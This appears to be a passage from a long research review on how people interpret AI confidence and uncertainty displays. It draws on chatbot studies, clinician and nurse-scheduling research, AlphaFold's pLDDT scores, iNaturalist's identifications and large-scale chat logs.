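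A helpful explanation can still be wrong about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects the model's actual computation, whether people understand it, and whether it helps them reach their goal. For automated fact-checking, the thesis presents a method for explaining the sources of uncertainty and a user study of how evidence and explanations help people validate a model's verdict. Mei and colleagues tested whether the cards helped, but not whether a card's stated reason caused the low score, so a reason such as "the location might have been confused" is best read as a suggestion for what to check.

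### Why accuracy rarely improves

People responded to clear statements of confidence in several of these experiments, whether phrases or numbers. Their final answers seldom improved, and the same was true in many of the classifier experiments. Kim and colleagues' study is the clearest exception. Villavicencio and colleagues adapted its design, using similar medical questions, links to check and yes-or-no answers, but their whole-reply score did not change agreement or accuracy.

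The two differ in the form of the signal. An "I'm not sure" in the first sentence of a reply is harder to overlook than a bar beside the reply, and it sounds like a warning. Self-stated scores are often high even for wrong answers, and a high score gives users no reason to check. Participants' expectations may also have changed. Many of those in the 2026 study already expected chatbots to make mistakes, even in the group that saw no uncertainty, so they had less to learn from a display. These explanations are only guesses, because no experiment here directly compares the phrase with the bar.

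The share of wrong answers in an experiment also affects what a warning can achieve. Suppose a hedge leads people to reject an extra 40% of the wrong answers and an extra 20% of the right ones. On yes-or-no questions,

change in accuracy = share wrong × 0.4 − share right × 0.2

Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points if half the answers are wrong, but falls by 17 if only 5% are. About half the replies in Villavicencio and colleagues' study were wrong, and the models in Steyvers and colleagues' exam experiments got about half the selected questions wrong. Current models make far fewer errors on ordinary factual questions, so hedges in their replies could do more harm than good unless they appear mainly on wrong answers.

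Some results depend on the model. Steyvers and colleagues measured the discrimination gap with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and Kapoor and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters. Newer models' explanations may make their uncertainty easier or harder to detect. The effect of length is more likely to persist because it depends on how people read. The samples are also modest. The largest of these experiments, by Kim and colleagues, had 404 participants, though a separate study of chatbot indicators had 5,151.

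### Clarifying questions

A confused model can also ask the user a question. The models in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game rarely did so, but current assistants ask more often, usually to find out what the user wants. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect how people treat the answer that follows.

In one experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements. Half the participants received a recommendation directly, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. One of each person's recommendations met every requirement, and each of the others broke one.

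In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user preferred to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty recommendation fit that preference but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The user could spot the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements on the same screen.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
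|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all requirements met | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, one requirement broken | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The questions made people feel that the assistant understood them better, and fewer of them had to ask for changes to suit their preferences. But people also read the recommendations more quickly and accepted more of the faulty ones. Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a survey about trust alone would not have shown the change.

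The extra acceptance was mostly limited to the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the mistake concerned one of those topics and 43% of the time when it concerned the topic the assistant had not raised, which was close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions. People also named the mistake in their requests for changes less often when the assistant had asked about that topic (23%) than when it had not (37%).

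Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that part of the task is settled, as it does in conversation between people. Or readers may think a paragraph that follows their own choice is well considered, and so only skim it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every answer shaped the recommendation. People may also have spent less time reading partly because they had already thought about two of the three topics while answering, and the researchers did not count that time.

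The researchers wrote the questions in this study in advance with the help of GPT-5, so the questions were not a response to confusion. They were about preferences that the user had not yet given. A question prompted by real confusion might have a different effect, because it also reveals that the model was unsure. Unlike a question about who will install a lock, "Did you mean the crow on the left or the one on the right?" shows the user that the model could not decide.

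If the same effect occurs with such questions, it would be a greater problem, because a model that asks when it is confused asks about the parts of a task it finds hardest, and users would then check those parts least. Zheng and colleagues propose that the system run extra checks on any part of an answer that it has asked about. They also suggest prompting users after the answer to check it against the original requirements, for example by comparing the delivery date with the deadline.

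## Interviews and surveys on what people take the states to mean

The experiments with classifiers and chatbots recorded what people did when they saw a confidence score, but few examined what people thought the score meant. Two users may accept the same answer at "85% confident" for different reasons. Interviews can reveal these reasons, but usually for only a handful of people. Surveys reach far more people, but they record what respondents believe they do or think they would want, which may not match what they do in practice.

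### One percentage, four meanings

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all regular users of AI tools, for an hour each. The participants looked at mock-ups of a conversation about medication side effects. The mock-ups showed the AI's confidence as a label, as a percentage, as a label that opened to give more detail, or through wording such as "I can't confirm this information".

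All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted the number in different ways. The right-hand column applies each interpretation to an imaginary reply with ten claims:

| What "85%" means to the reader | What follows for ten claims |
|---|---|
| The chance that the reply is right | There is a 15% chance of an error somewhere |
| The share of the reply that is accurate | One or two claims are wrong |
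| How closely the reply follows its source | One or two claims depart from the source, which may itself be wrong |
| Proof that the system has already checked | The user has nothing left to check |

People can take high confidence to mean that a reply is probably free of errors, or that it is mostly correct, which sounds similar but means that it certainly contains at least one error. The most dangerous interpretation is that the model has checked the reply. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. Token probabilities, repeated sampling and a model's stated confidence involve no such check.

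Several people switched from one meaning of "confidence" to another during the same interview, so a survey that asked them once what it meant would have recorded a firm view that they didn't have.

Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague unless the system explains how it arrived at the number. A label was often enough for simple questions. One 17-year-old wanted the figure to be 100% for a question about a drug, although no system could truthfully guarantee that.

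The participants also expected that a correct answer with low confidence would seem odd but acceptable, while a wrong answer with high confidence would damage their trust and put them off using the chatbot. Many wanted sources beside the score so they could judge the evidence themselves, but admitted they might not open the links when in a hurry.

A sample of eight people under 30 can't show how common each interpretation is. But every interpretation came from regular users looking at plain, realistic designs, so a designer can't assume that users will understand "85% confidence" without an explanation.

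### Words are no more precise

A designer who gives up on numbers and writes "very likely" meets an older problem. Psychologists have been asking people to turn such phrases into percentages for over half a century. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several of these studies into one table of averages:

| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
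| Somewhat likely | 59% |
| Not likely | 21% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

The averages fall in a sensible order, but individual readers differ widely. In one of the pooled studies, about a quarter of readers put "likely" at 55% or less, close to even odds, and about another quarter put it at 85% or more, which is the average for "very likely".

Such differences can change what people do. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 72% confident in an answer and the display says "likely". If a mistake is four times as bad as the trouble of checking, a user should accept an answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A user who takes "likely" to mean 85% will accept this answer, while one who takes it to mean 55% will check it, which is the better choice at 72%.

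"Possible" is vaguer still. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models put doubt into words, gives it a range of 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as five phrases whose readings overlap enough across studies to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work. Both can be true because the averages of different studies may agree even when the individual readers in each study do not.

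According to the same review, the probability people take a phrase to mean also depends on the event it describes. They take it to mean a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. When two events are equally common, they assign a higher probability to the one with worse consequences. A patient might therefore think an "unlikely" dangerous side effect is more probable than an "unlikely" mild one, even if both are equally rare.

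Most of this research is about the chance of an event, whereas a reported state is about the chance that an answer is right. A chatbot can be highly confident that a side effect is unlikely, and a user who sees both phrases has to distinguish the two probabilities.

Some developers choose a model's hedges using the average probability people assign to each phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes these averages from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which covers 35 phrases from "impossible" to "definite". This makes the model's wording consistent, but it suits only the average reader. Writing "likely (72%)" would show how high the probability is but leave unclear what it is a probability of.

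### How users say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially about some topics:

| Topic | Said it was important |
|---|---|
| Health and medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday information | 59% |
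| Relationships and family | 58% |
| Role-play, entertainment or games | 42% |

But few users sought this information out. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were among the least common ways of checking a reply. The most common were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written about the topic.

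These answers are compatible. Calling a warning important is easy, while requesting one takes effort and requires the user to think of it. Some users may also doubt that a chatbot can rate itself, and the benchmarks of stated confidence partly support that doubt. The survey had no question about reasons, so we can't separate these explanations. The results do show that a product can't rely on users to ask for warnings, and that a confidence display competes with users' existing habits.

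Nearly everyone claimed to check at least some of the time. Only 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The other 94.7% seem to include anyone who answered between "never" and "always", so the figure is a poor measure of how much people check. On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume replies are accurate unless proven otherwise.

About four in five participants had noticed a false or inaccurate reply in the past month. The rest may have received none, or may have missed them.

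### Judging a single screenshot

In the third part of the work, an experiment within a survey in June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a short exchange with a chatbot. Each person saw one question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or what dose of the drug labetalol treats high blood pressure, with either a right or a wrong answer.

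One group saw no indicator. The others saw one of five designs:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording in the reply that sounded sure or doubtful

After at least 30 seconds, people rated the accuracy of the answer, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it, each from 1 to 5.

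About 4,100 people saw a design that signalled confidence. Those who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. This difference is small, since individual ratings varied by around 0.9 points. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw high confidence would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

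The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was just as small, 3.77 against 3.62. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so an uninformative signal changed the ratings as much as the answer's content did. The errors in the wrong answers were obvious, at least to an expert. One was to water a snake plant every day, and another was to start labetalol at five times the correct dose.

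The type of indicator made little difference. Readers trusted labels most and percentages least, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Readers may have trusted labels more because "high" let them imagine a figure above 85%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no type differed significantly from any other in perceived accuracy.

They then told people whether the answer was right and asked them again about trust and overall impression, but not accuracy. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on either rating. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

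Indicators may still be useful. A confidence display helps people who don't know whether an answer is right, and those who have just been told no longer need it. Outside an experiment, many users act on their first impression, which is what the indicators affected.

Trust also fell more on average for people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than for those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes are especially harmful and that cautious indicators may be preferable. The interviews support this, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because high-confidence displays generally produced better ratings at first, and those ratings had to drop more to reach the same final level.

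Medical answers got lower accuracy ratings overall, but the difference in ratings between high and low confidence did not vary significantly with the topic. Warren and colleagues nevertheless suggest that confidence displays had less effect on the medical question. Each topic had only one question, so the medical results come from a single question about labetalol.

Asking people to judge one screenshot can show how a display changes their first impression. Because the researchers assigned the displays at random to thousands of people, the small effect of showing high or low confidence is almost certainly real. The method can't show whether people would have opened a source, looked up the dose or followed the advice. It also can't show what happens after a week of use, when people might have learned that the "low" label is usually right, or that it appears on everything.

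The effect in daily use could be larger or smaller. Warren and colleagues point out that people with no decision to make had little reason to attend to the indicator. But during the half-minute wait, participants probably gave it more attention than a user in the middle of a conversation would.

### Different causes, different displays

In theory, confusion and ignorance call for different responses. People can compare two answers if they know that both are plausible, or set the model's prediction aside if they know that it has seen few such cases. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) noted that little was known about how decision-makers use this distinction.

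In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians. The survey described an AI agent that prescribes on its own and hands a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. In one scenario, the agent was unsure because several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one. In the other, it was unsure because its training data contained few patients like the one being treated. The clinicians did not see the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

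They then chose what the screen should show in each case:

| Preferred screen | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar patient |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Anything else, including "unsure" | 13.7% | 16.2% |

LaRocco and colleagues call the second option abstention, because the agent gives no recommendation. Both shifts were highly significant. In the ambiguous case, a clear majority of clinicians favored something close to a "confused between" display. In the unfamiliar case, no option had a majority, and more than a third of the clinicians still wanted the agent's list of options. Some wrote that they would like both.

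When asked whether the two situations differed in a way that should change their review, 59.8% of respondents said the situations called for fundamentally different approaches, 9.8% saw minor differences, and 22.7% would approach both the same way.

Participants stated these preferences in response to one-sentence vignettes. None of them saw a patient's record, used either screen or chose a drug. A clinician who asks for the data alone might be glad of the list at the end of a long shift, or might make worse choices with it.

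The wording may also have contributed to the result. The first scenario mentions "multiple drug options", which nearly repeats one of the choices, a summary of competing drug options. The clinicians had also just considered whether the two scenarios were different, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

The vignettes stated the cause of the uncertainty as a fact, but a real agent would have to infer it from measures of confusion and ignorance, which can fail to distinguish the two. If it misclassified an unfamiliar patient as an ambiguous one, it would show a list of drugs in a situation where nearly half of these clinicians wanted no list.

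The respondents came mostly from one university hospital system and were wary of AI prescribing. At most 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Most (67.4%) said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent handed over cases when its calibrated confidence was low, and few would have accepted it even with that safeguard.

A reported state may also affect who gets the blame. The survey described a patient who had a serious reaction after a clinician reviewed the agent's prescription and agreed with it. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible when the agent had reported low rather than high confidence, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This result is tentative because LaRocco and colleagues had not planned the comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests. If it holds up, clinicians may take "low confidence"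 partly as a warning that they now bear the risk.

### "What do I do with the uncertainty?"

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff to think aloud while using a working prototype. Twelve of them planned shifts as part of their job. The prototype forecast how many nurses a ward would need over the next 30 days and how many would be absent.

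A line showed the most likely value for each day. In two of the three versions, a lighter band around the line showed the range of other plausible values, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. An information button explained this.

People used the forecasts much better than the bands showing their uncertainty. The researchers scored people's answers from 0 to 1, taking off points both for days they missed and for days they chose wrongly. People averaged about 0.95 when picking the days on which the plan needed changing. They averaged 0.38 when picking the days with the least uncertain forecast of demand, and 0.31 when picking those with the most uncertain forecast of absences.

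The usual mistake was to judge uncertainty by the height of the band instead of its width. Suppose the forecast for Monday is ten nurses, with a band from nine to eleven, and Tuesday's is six, with a band from three to nine. Tuesday's forecast is far less certain, but Monday's band reaches higher. One participant picked a day as the most uncertain because the band had "a peak there". Others mistook the band for the forecast itself. People who had read the explanation still made these mistakes.

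The third version added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened. With it, people found more of the days with the most uncertain absences, but did slightly worse on the days with the least uncertain demand. Everyone saw this version last, so practice may explain any improvement.

Participants could understand the band without knowing how to use it. "What do I do with the uncertainty??" one asked. An experienced planner said that it was of little use to be told that the program was uncertain, but would schedule spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting advice like this on the screen. Nine people wanted to know why some days were harder to predict than others, which the prototype did not show.

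The bands also made people less sure of their decisions. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 5.00 without the band, 3.94 with it, and 4.44 with the band and last month's results. Only the first two differed significantly. A drop can be appropriate, because an uncertain forecast should make a planner less sure. But people who confuse the height of a band with its width lose confidence for reasons unrelated to the quality of the forecast. The researchers had also drawn the bands by hand to suit the questions, so nobody could have learned from them how reliable the forecasts were.

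Earlier interviews were more encouraging. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied 17 people without special training as they worked on a hypothetical task about house prices. Some saw predictions with uncertainty information. According to Rollwagen and colleagues' summary, this information prompted people to think more deliberately and analytically, which reduced over-reliance.

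Both studies are small, and they differ in task, display and participants, so neither refutes the other. Someone judging a single house price may have time to ask why a prediction is uncertain, so information that slows them down could help. The same information could frustrate a ward manager with a month of shifts to fill, who may mainly want to know which days need another nurse.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

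Users in several of these studies asked for reasons as well as scores, but reasons can also mislead, even when they are true. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The researchers asked 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, about a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index.

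Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall, a map of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary, the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the model itself as a diagram or an equation. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two.

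For statements that could be judged from the explanation, 85% answered correctly for the map, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the smallest change and 50% for the model itself. For statements that could not, the highest figure was 39%, for the smallest change. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average.

The map and the importance chart were the easiest to understand, and people also rated them the easiest, but they misled people the most. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

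The test itself may explain part of this. One statement about the importance chart was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how much each measurement matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. Many people know that excess weight is associated with diabetes, and may have answered from that knowledge without misreading the chart. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences between explanations could arise because some statements were harder than others.

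Even so, people could make similar mistakes with explanations of confidence. In Le and colleagues' example, higher pay would lower the model's confidence that an employee will resign. A manager might conclude that pay is the main reason people leave, or that a raise would keep this person. The explanation supports neither conclusion, because it only describes what would change the model's confidence, and the same change may not affect the employee's decision.

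People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking a suggestion themselves. When Rollwagen and colleagues added short reasons to the prototype's suggestions for changing shifts, people spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions and a smaller share on the shift plan. They accepted about as many suggestions with reasons (4.5 out of six) as without (4.4). The researchers suspect that the reasons reassured people instead of giving them something to evaluate. This is plausible, but the shift in viewing time could also reflect the extra text people had to read, since the amount of time they spent on the plan did not reliably change.

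Users can over-read a reported state in the same way. "Confused between crow and rook" describes which answers the model's evidence supports. A birdwatcher could easily take it to mean that the bird must be one of the two, when it might be a magpie, which the model was never trained to recognize. None of these studies tested whether users make that inference. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits openly, which here might mean adding "or a species this app can't recognize". Such a note should probably be part of the label, because an explanation behind a button did not prevent the planners from misreading the bands.

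## Evidence from systems in use

People in an experiment answer questions that a researcher chose, and a mistake usually costs them a small bonus at most. Users of a working system ask their own questions, bear the consequences of mistakes, and may see the same confidence display hundreds of times, so they can learn how much to trust it. But nobody assigns them to displays at random, so causes are hard to establish. If people check hedged answers more often than plain ones, the hedge may have prompted them to check, or the questions may have been hard for both them and the model.

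### AlphaFold's colours

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions. Every amino acid in a predicted structure has a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test).

The score predicts a grade, and *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains that calculating the grade requires an experimental structure. One takes pairs of atoms that lie close together in that structure, finds the share of their distances that the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four shares. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) For example, if 20 distances matter for a residue and the predicted structure gets 12, 16, 19 and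 20 of them right at the four tolerances, the shares are 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 1, and the grade is 84 out of 100.

A new prediction has no experimental structure to compare with, so one part of the network estimates the grade from 384 numbers that represent the residue. DeepMind trained that part on proteins with known structures. It works much like the probes that researchers fit to language models.

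A pLDDT of 84 therefore does not mean there is an 84% chance that the residue is in the right place. It is closer to one interpretation of "85%" in Warren and colleagues' interviews, that 85% of a reply is accurate.

The database sorts the scores into four bands and colours each residue by band. Residues scoring above 90 are dark blue ("very high"), those from 70 to 90 light blue ("confident"), those from 50 to 70 yellow ("low"), and those below 50 orange ("very low"). According to *pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which hosts the database, both the protein's backbone and its side chains are typically accurate above 90. Above 70, the backbone is usually correct but some side chains are misplaced.

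Fixed bands have the same drawback here as in iRecord. Scores of 71 and 89 are both blue, while 69 is yellow. The molecular viewer UCSF ChimeraX blends its colours gradually, so users can see that 69 and 71 are nearly equal (*ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*).

### Two reasons for orange

EMBL-EBI gives scientists two explanations for a very low AlphaFold confidence score. The region of the protein may be naturally flexible or disordered and have no fixed shape to predict, or it may have a definite shape that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. The first is uncertainty in the protein itself and the second is ignorance, but both typically produce a score below 50.

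A biologist would respond to the two cases differently, because an experiment could reveal the missing shape in the second, while the first has no single shape to find. Both have the same colour, so the biologist needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as the output of a program that predicts disorder from the sequence.

*Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) reports that 30% to 40% of all residues fall in the two lower confidence bands across 49 species whose complete sets of proteins AlphaFold has predicted. Disorder accounts for a considerable part of this, and a low score is a good sign of it. On one benchmark the paper cites, AlphaFold detected disordered regions better than a leading purpose-built program. But many low-scoring residues are packed inside the protein or lie outside any long low-scoring stretch, which does not look like disorder.

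Some low confidence scores are too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) identified 551 predictions of human proteins in which a low-scoring stretch of at least 30 residues had realistic packing and geometry. Some of these stretches closely matched experimental structures. It is hard to tell how many do, because only 35 of the 551 predictions had an experimental structure that covered a significant part of the low-scoring residues.

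### Errors in the blue regions

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with crystal structures that other scientists had recently solved. They laid each prediction over the experimental structure and measured how far apart the matching backbone atoms were:

| pLDDT | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
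| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row shows how much experimental structures of the same protein differ when it crystallises in two ways. Errors rise steadily as the score falls, so the colours are informative. But one in ten dark blue residues was badly out of place, twice the rate seen between experimental structures.

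Dark blue also covered 86% of the residues in this sample, so roughly two-thirds of the errors above 2 Å were in dark blue regions. A biologist who checked only the yellow and orange parts would have missed most of these errors. Dark blue regions would contain a much smaller share of the errors across all human proteins, where only 36% of residues are dark blue (scoring above 90).

Part of the 10% comes from how the table counts errors, not from a fault in the score. Proteins often consist of several compact units, called domains, and a prediction can get each domain right but tilt one relative to another. The tilted atoms count as errors in the table, although pLDDT covers only the distances between neighbours. When Terwilliger and colleagues used software to bend the predictions towards the overall shape of the real proteins, the median difference between the structures fell from 1.0 to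 0.4 Å.

Their comparison of side chains avoids this problem because they attached each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone. Among residues with scores of 70 or more, 20% of side chains differed noticeably from the experimental structure and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Predictions also contradicted the data for 53 (7%) of the 733 residues that mattered enough to biologists for the original publications to discuss them by name.

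AlphaFold has a second score, the predicted aligned error, for the placement of domains. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* tells scientists always to read the two scores together. But the database shows the second score in a square plot beside the protein, and someone who looks only at a solid blue structure could easily assume that its domains are arranged correctly.

A high score can also mislead when the prediction is correct only under conditions the user is not studying. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape on its own and folds only when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold predicts the folded shape with high confidence, and EMBL-EBI notes that the bound structure was in AlphaFold's training data. The prediction is accurate for the bound protein, but a biologist studying the free one cannot tell from the confidence colouring that it does not apply.

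Other high scores belong to shapes that are probably impossible. Sarti and Cazals describe two recurring types that often score above 70: helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, and a kind of coiled sheet. They built a second score that measures how tightly residues are packed around each point and compares the result with labelled examples. These shapes get low values on it. Sarti and Cazals can't state its accuracy because they generated some of the labels with approximate rules.

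All these comparisons test the score, and none recorded how biologists read the colours. There are signs that specialists use the score as a filter. Terwilliger and colleagues, for instance, left out residues below 70 when they compared side chains. They recommend treating even very confident predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment. Most users of a consumer app, unlike structural biologists, cannot follow that advice.

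### A broader name when the species is unclear

iNaturalist, the nature platform, handles uncertainty in its image recognition by giving a less specific answer. Above its list of possible species, it can place a recommendation in the form "We're pretty sure it is in the genus…", wording that a user quotes on the iNaturalist Forum. The title of another thread there mentions a "pretty sure" genus suggestion and shows activity in February 2026, so the label seems to have lasted.

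According to a comment under iNaturalist's *New computer vision model*, apparently by a member of staff, the system adds up species scores along the branches of the tree of life until it reaches a broader group with a higher combined score. The young bird from the earlier example scored 0.48 for crow and 0.47 for rook. Both species belong to the genus *Corvus*, which therefore gets 0.95. If the threshold were 0.90, the app would be "pretty sure" of *Corvus*. The distant silhouette has only 0.69 for crow and rook together. Adding the jackdaw, which some checklists place in a genus of its own, brings the total to 1, so the app would answer with the crow family.

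Unlike a list of the rivals, "crow family" is still correct if the silhouette is a magpie. But a group name loses detail, since *Corvus* also includes the ravens. The rule also depends on look-alikes being related. A hoverfly can look very like a wasp, but the two belong to different orders, and the first familiar group that contains both is the insects.

The recommendation can contradict the list below it. Suppose one species scores 0.30 and no other species in its genus is likely, while three species in another genus score 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20. The first species heads the list, but the system recommends the second genus because its scores total 0.67. A user who doesn't know the rule would probably think this is a bug.

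Early figures from iNaturalist show the benefit of suggesting a broader group. In July 2017, a user of its discussion group complained that the new identification tool was leading people to post wildly wrong species (SummitMetroParks-NaturalResources, 2017, *Identification Tool Suggestions*). Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's co-director, replied with results from 50,000 test photographs. The top species was correct for 57% of them. The system recommended a broader group for 77% of the photographs, and 93% of those recommendations were right. For the other 23%, it displayed a message that it was not confident enough. About 72% of all the photographs therefore got a correct broader group and 5% got a wrong one. iNaturalist has since replaced the model, so these figures are better evidence about the design than about the present app.

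When a journalist tested the app for Canadian Geographic, it reported that it was "pretty sure" a green beetle from Ecuador belonged to the tribe Chrysomelini and listed ten possible species. A few days later, someone in the iNaturalist community identified the beetle as *Calligrapha fulvipes*.

iNaturalist has been wary of showing the scores themselves. In iNaturalist Forum's *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a member of the team explains that the interfaces left them out because people would be tempted to read them as confidence and rely on them over their own judgement. The policy did not hold everywhere, since the puzzled *Trillium* user had seen percentages in the iPhone app.

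The list also depends on location. iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains that, by default, the app shows only similar-looking species that a second model predicts will be in the area, if there are any. This removes absurd suggestions, such as one that a user in Vermont reported in 2017 for a plant that could not grow there. It could also hide the right answer when a bird has strayed far from its usual range.

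### Uncertainty the user can reduce

Seek, a simpler app from the same organisation, shows the network's state before the user takes a photograph. iNaturalist described the version it released in April 2019 as showing a name on the camera screen that becomes more specific as the user fills the frame or finds a better angle. When the name reaches species level, the app prompts the user to take the picture. Users of the previous version had to take a photograph first and were frustrated when repeated attempts produced no match.

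Seek's display works well for uncertainty that the user can remove. A user who sees only "beetles" can move closer and see whether the identification changes, whereas a planner looking at a wide forecast band had to ask what to do with it.

Users soon reported that the app would identify a species and then, at the slightest movement, drop back to the genus. A member of the team explained that it classified about one frame a second, treating each as a separate photograph, and hoped to average several frames in a later release. Another advised users to press the button as soon as a species appeared.

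That advice makes false confidence more likely. If one frame in fifty gave a wrong species and the frames were independent, someone who watched for twenty seconds would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one wrong species. The real chance would be lower because successive frames are similar, but anyone who keeps looking until a species appears will get some accidental matches. Averaging across frames would reduce both these matches and the flicker.

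iNaturalist records every identification that people make with its suggestions, but these records are limited evidence of trust. Loarie, who often used the list of suggestions to enter names quickly without typing them, pointed out that choosing a name from the list does not show that the user needed it.

### Half a million replies to chatbots

Conversation logs have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two collections covering 2023 to 2025. One contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to donate.

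A language model sorted the users' messages into *checking* the answer (such as "What is your source?"), *challenging* it (correcting it or claiming it is wrong) and *accepting* it (carrying on without doing either). About a quarter of the messages fit none of these categories, often because the answer made no checkable claim. Of the remaining 368,644 messages, 28.7% were checks or challenges.

One person reviewed 200 messages that the language model had labeled as checks and 200 that it had labeled as challenges, and agreed with 89% of the check labels and 92% of the challenge labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

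Biswas and Lin used lists of phrases to find hedges, disclaimers and other features in the answers. They then compared how often users checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, with and without each feature. The comparison allows for the conversation's opening topic, the length of the answer, the model and a few other factors:

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
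| Hedge or stated limit on certainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strong claim of certainty | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to check or confirm | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

A value of 1 means no difference. If users sent 12 checks for every 100 acceptances after plain answers, they would send about 13 after hedged ones. Hedging was the only feature clearly associated more with checking than with challenging, and the gap was only 6%. The pattern was stronger in conversations about technical problems, where hedged answers were followed by slightly more checks and noticeably fewer challenges. For example, a user who reads that the fault "may" be in the settings file might ask how to confirm it.

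This effect looks much weaker than that of "I'm not sure, but…" in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible, because the experiment tested one prominent phrase, while the phrase lists count any hedge anywhere in a reply. In the logs, 62% of Grok's answers contained a hedge, which is too many to give users much help in choosing which answers to check.

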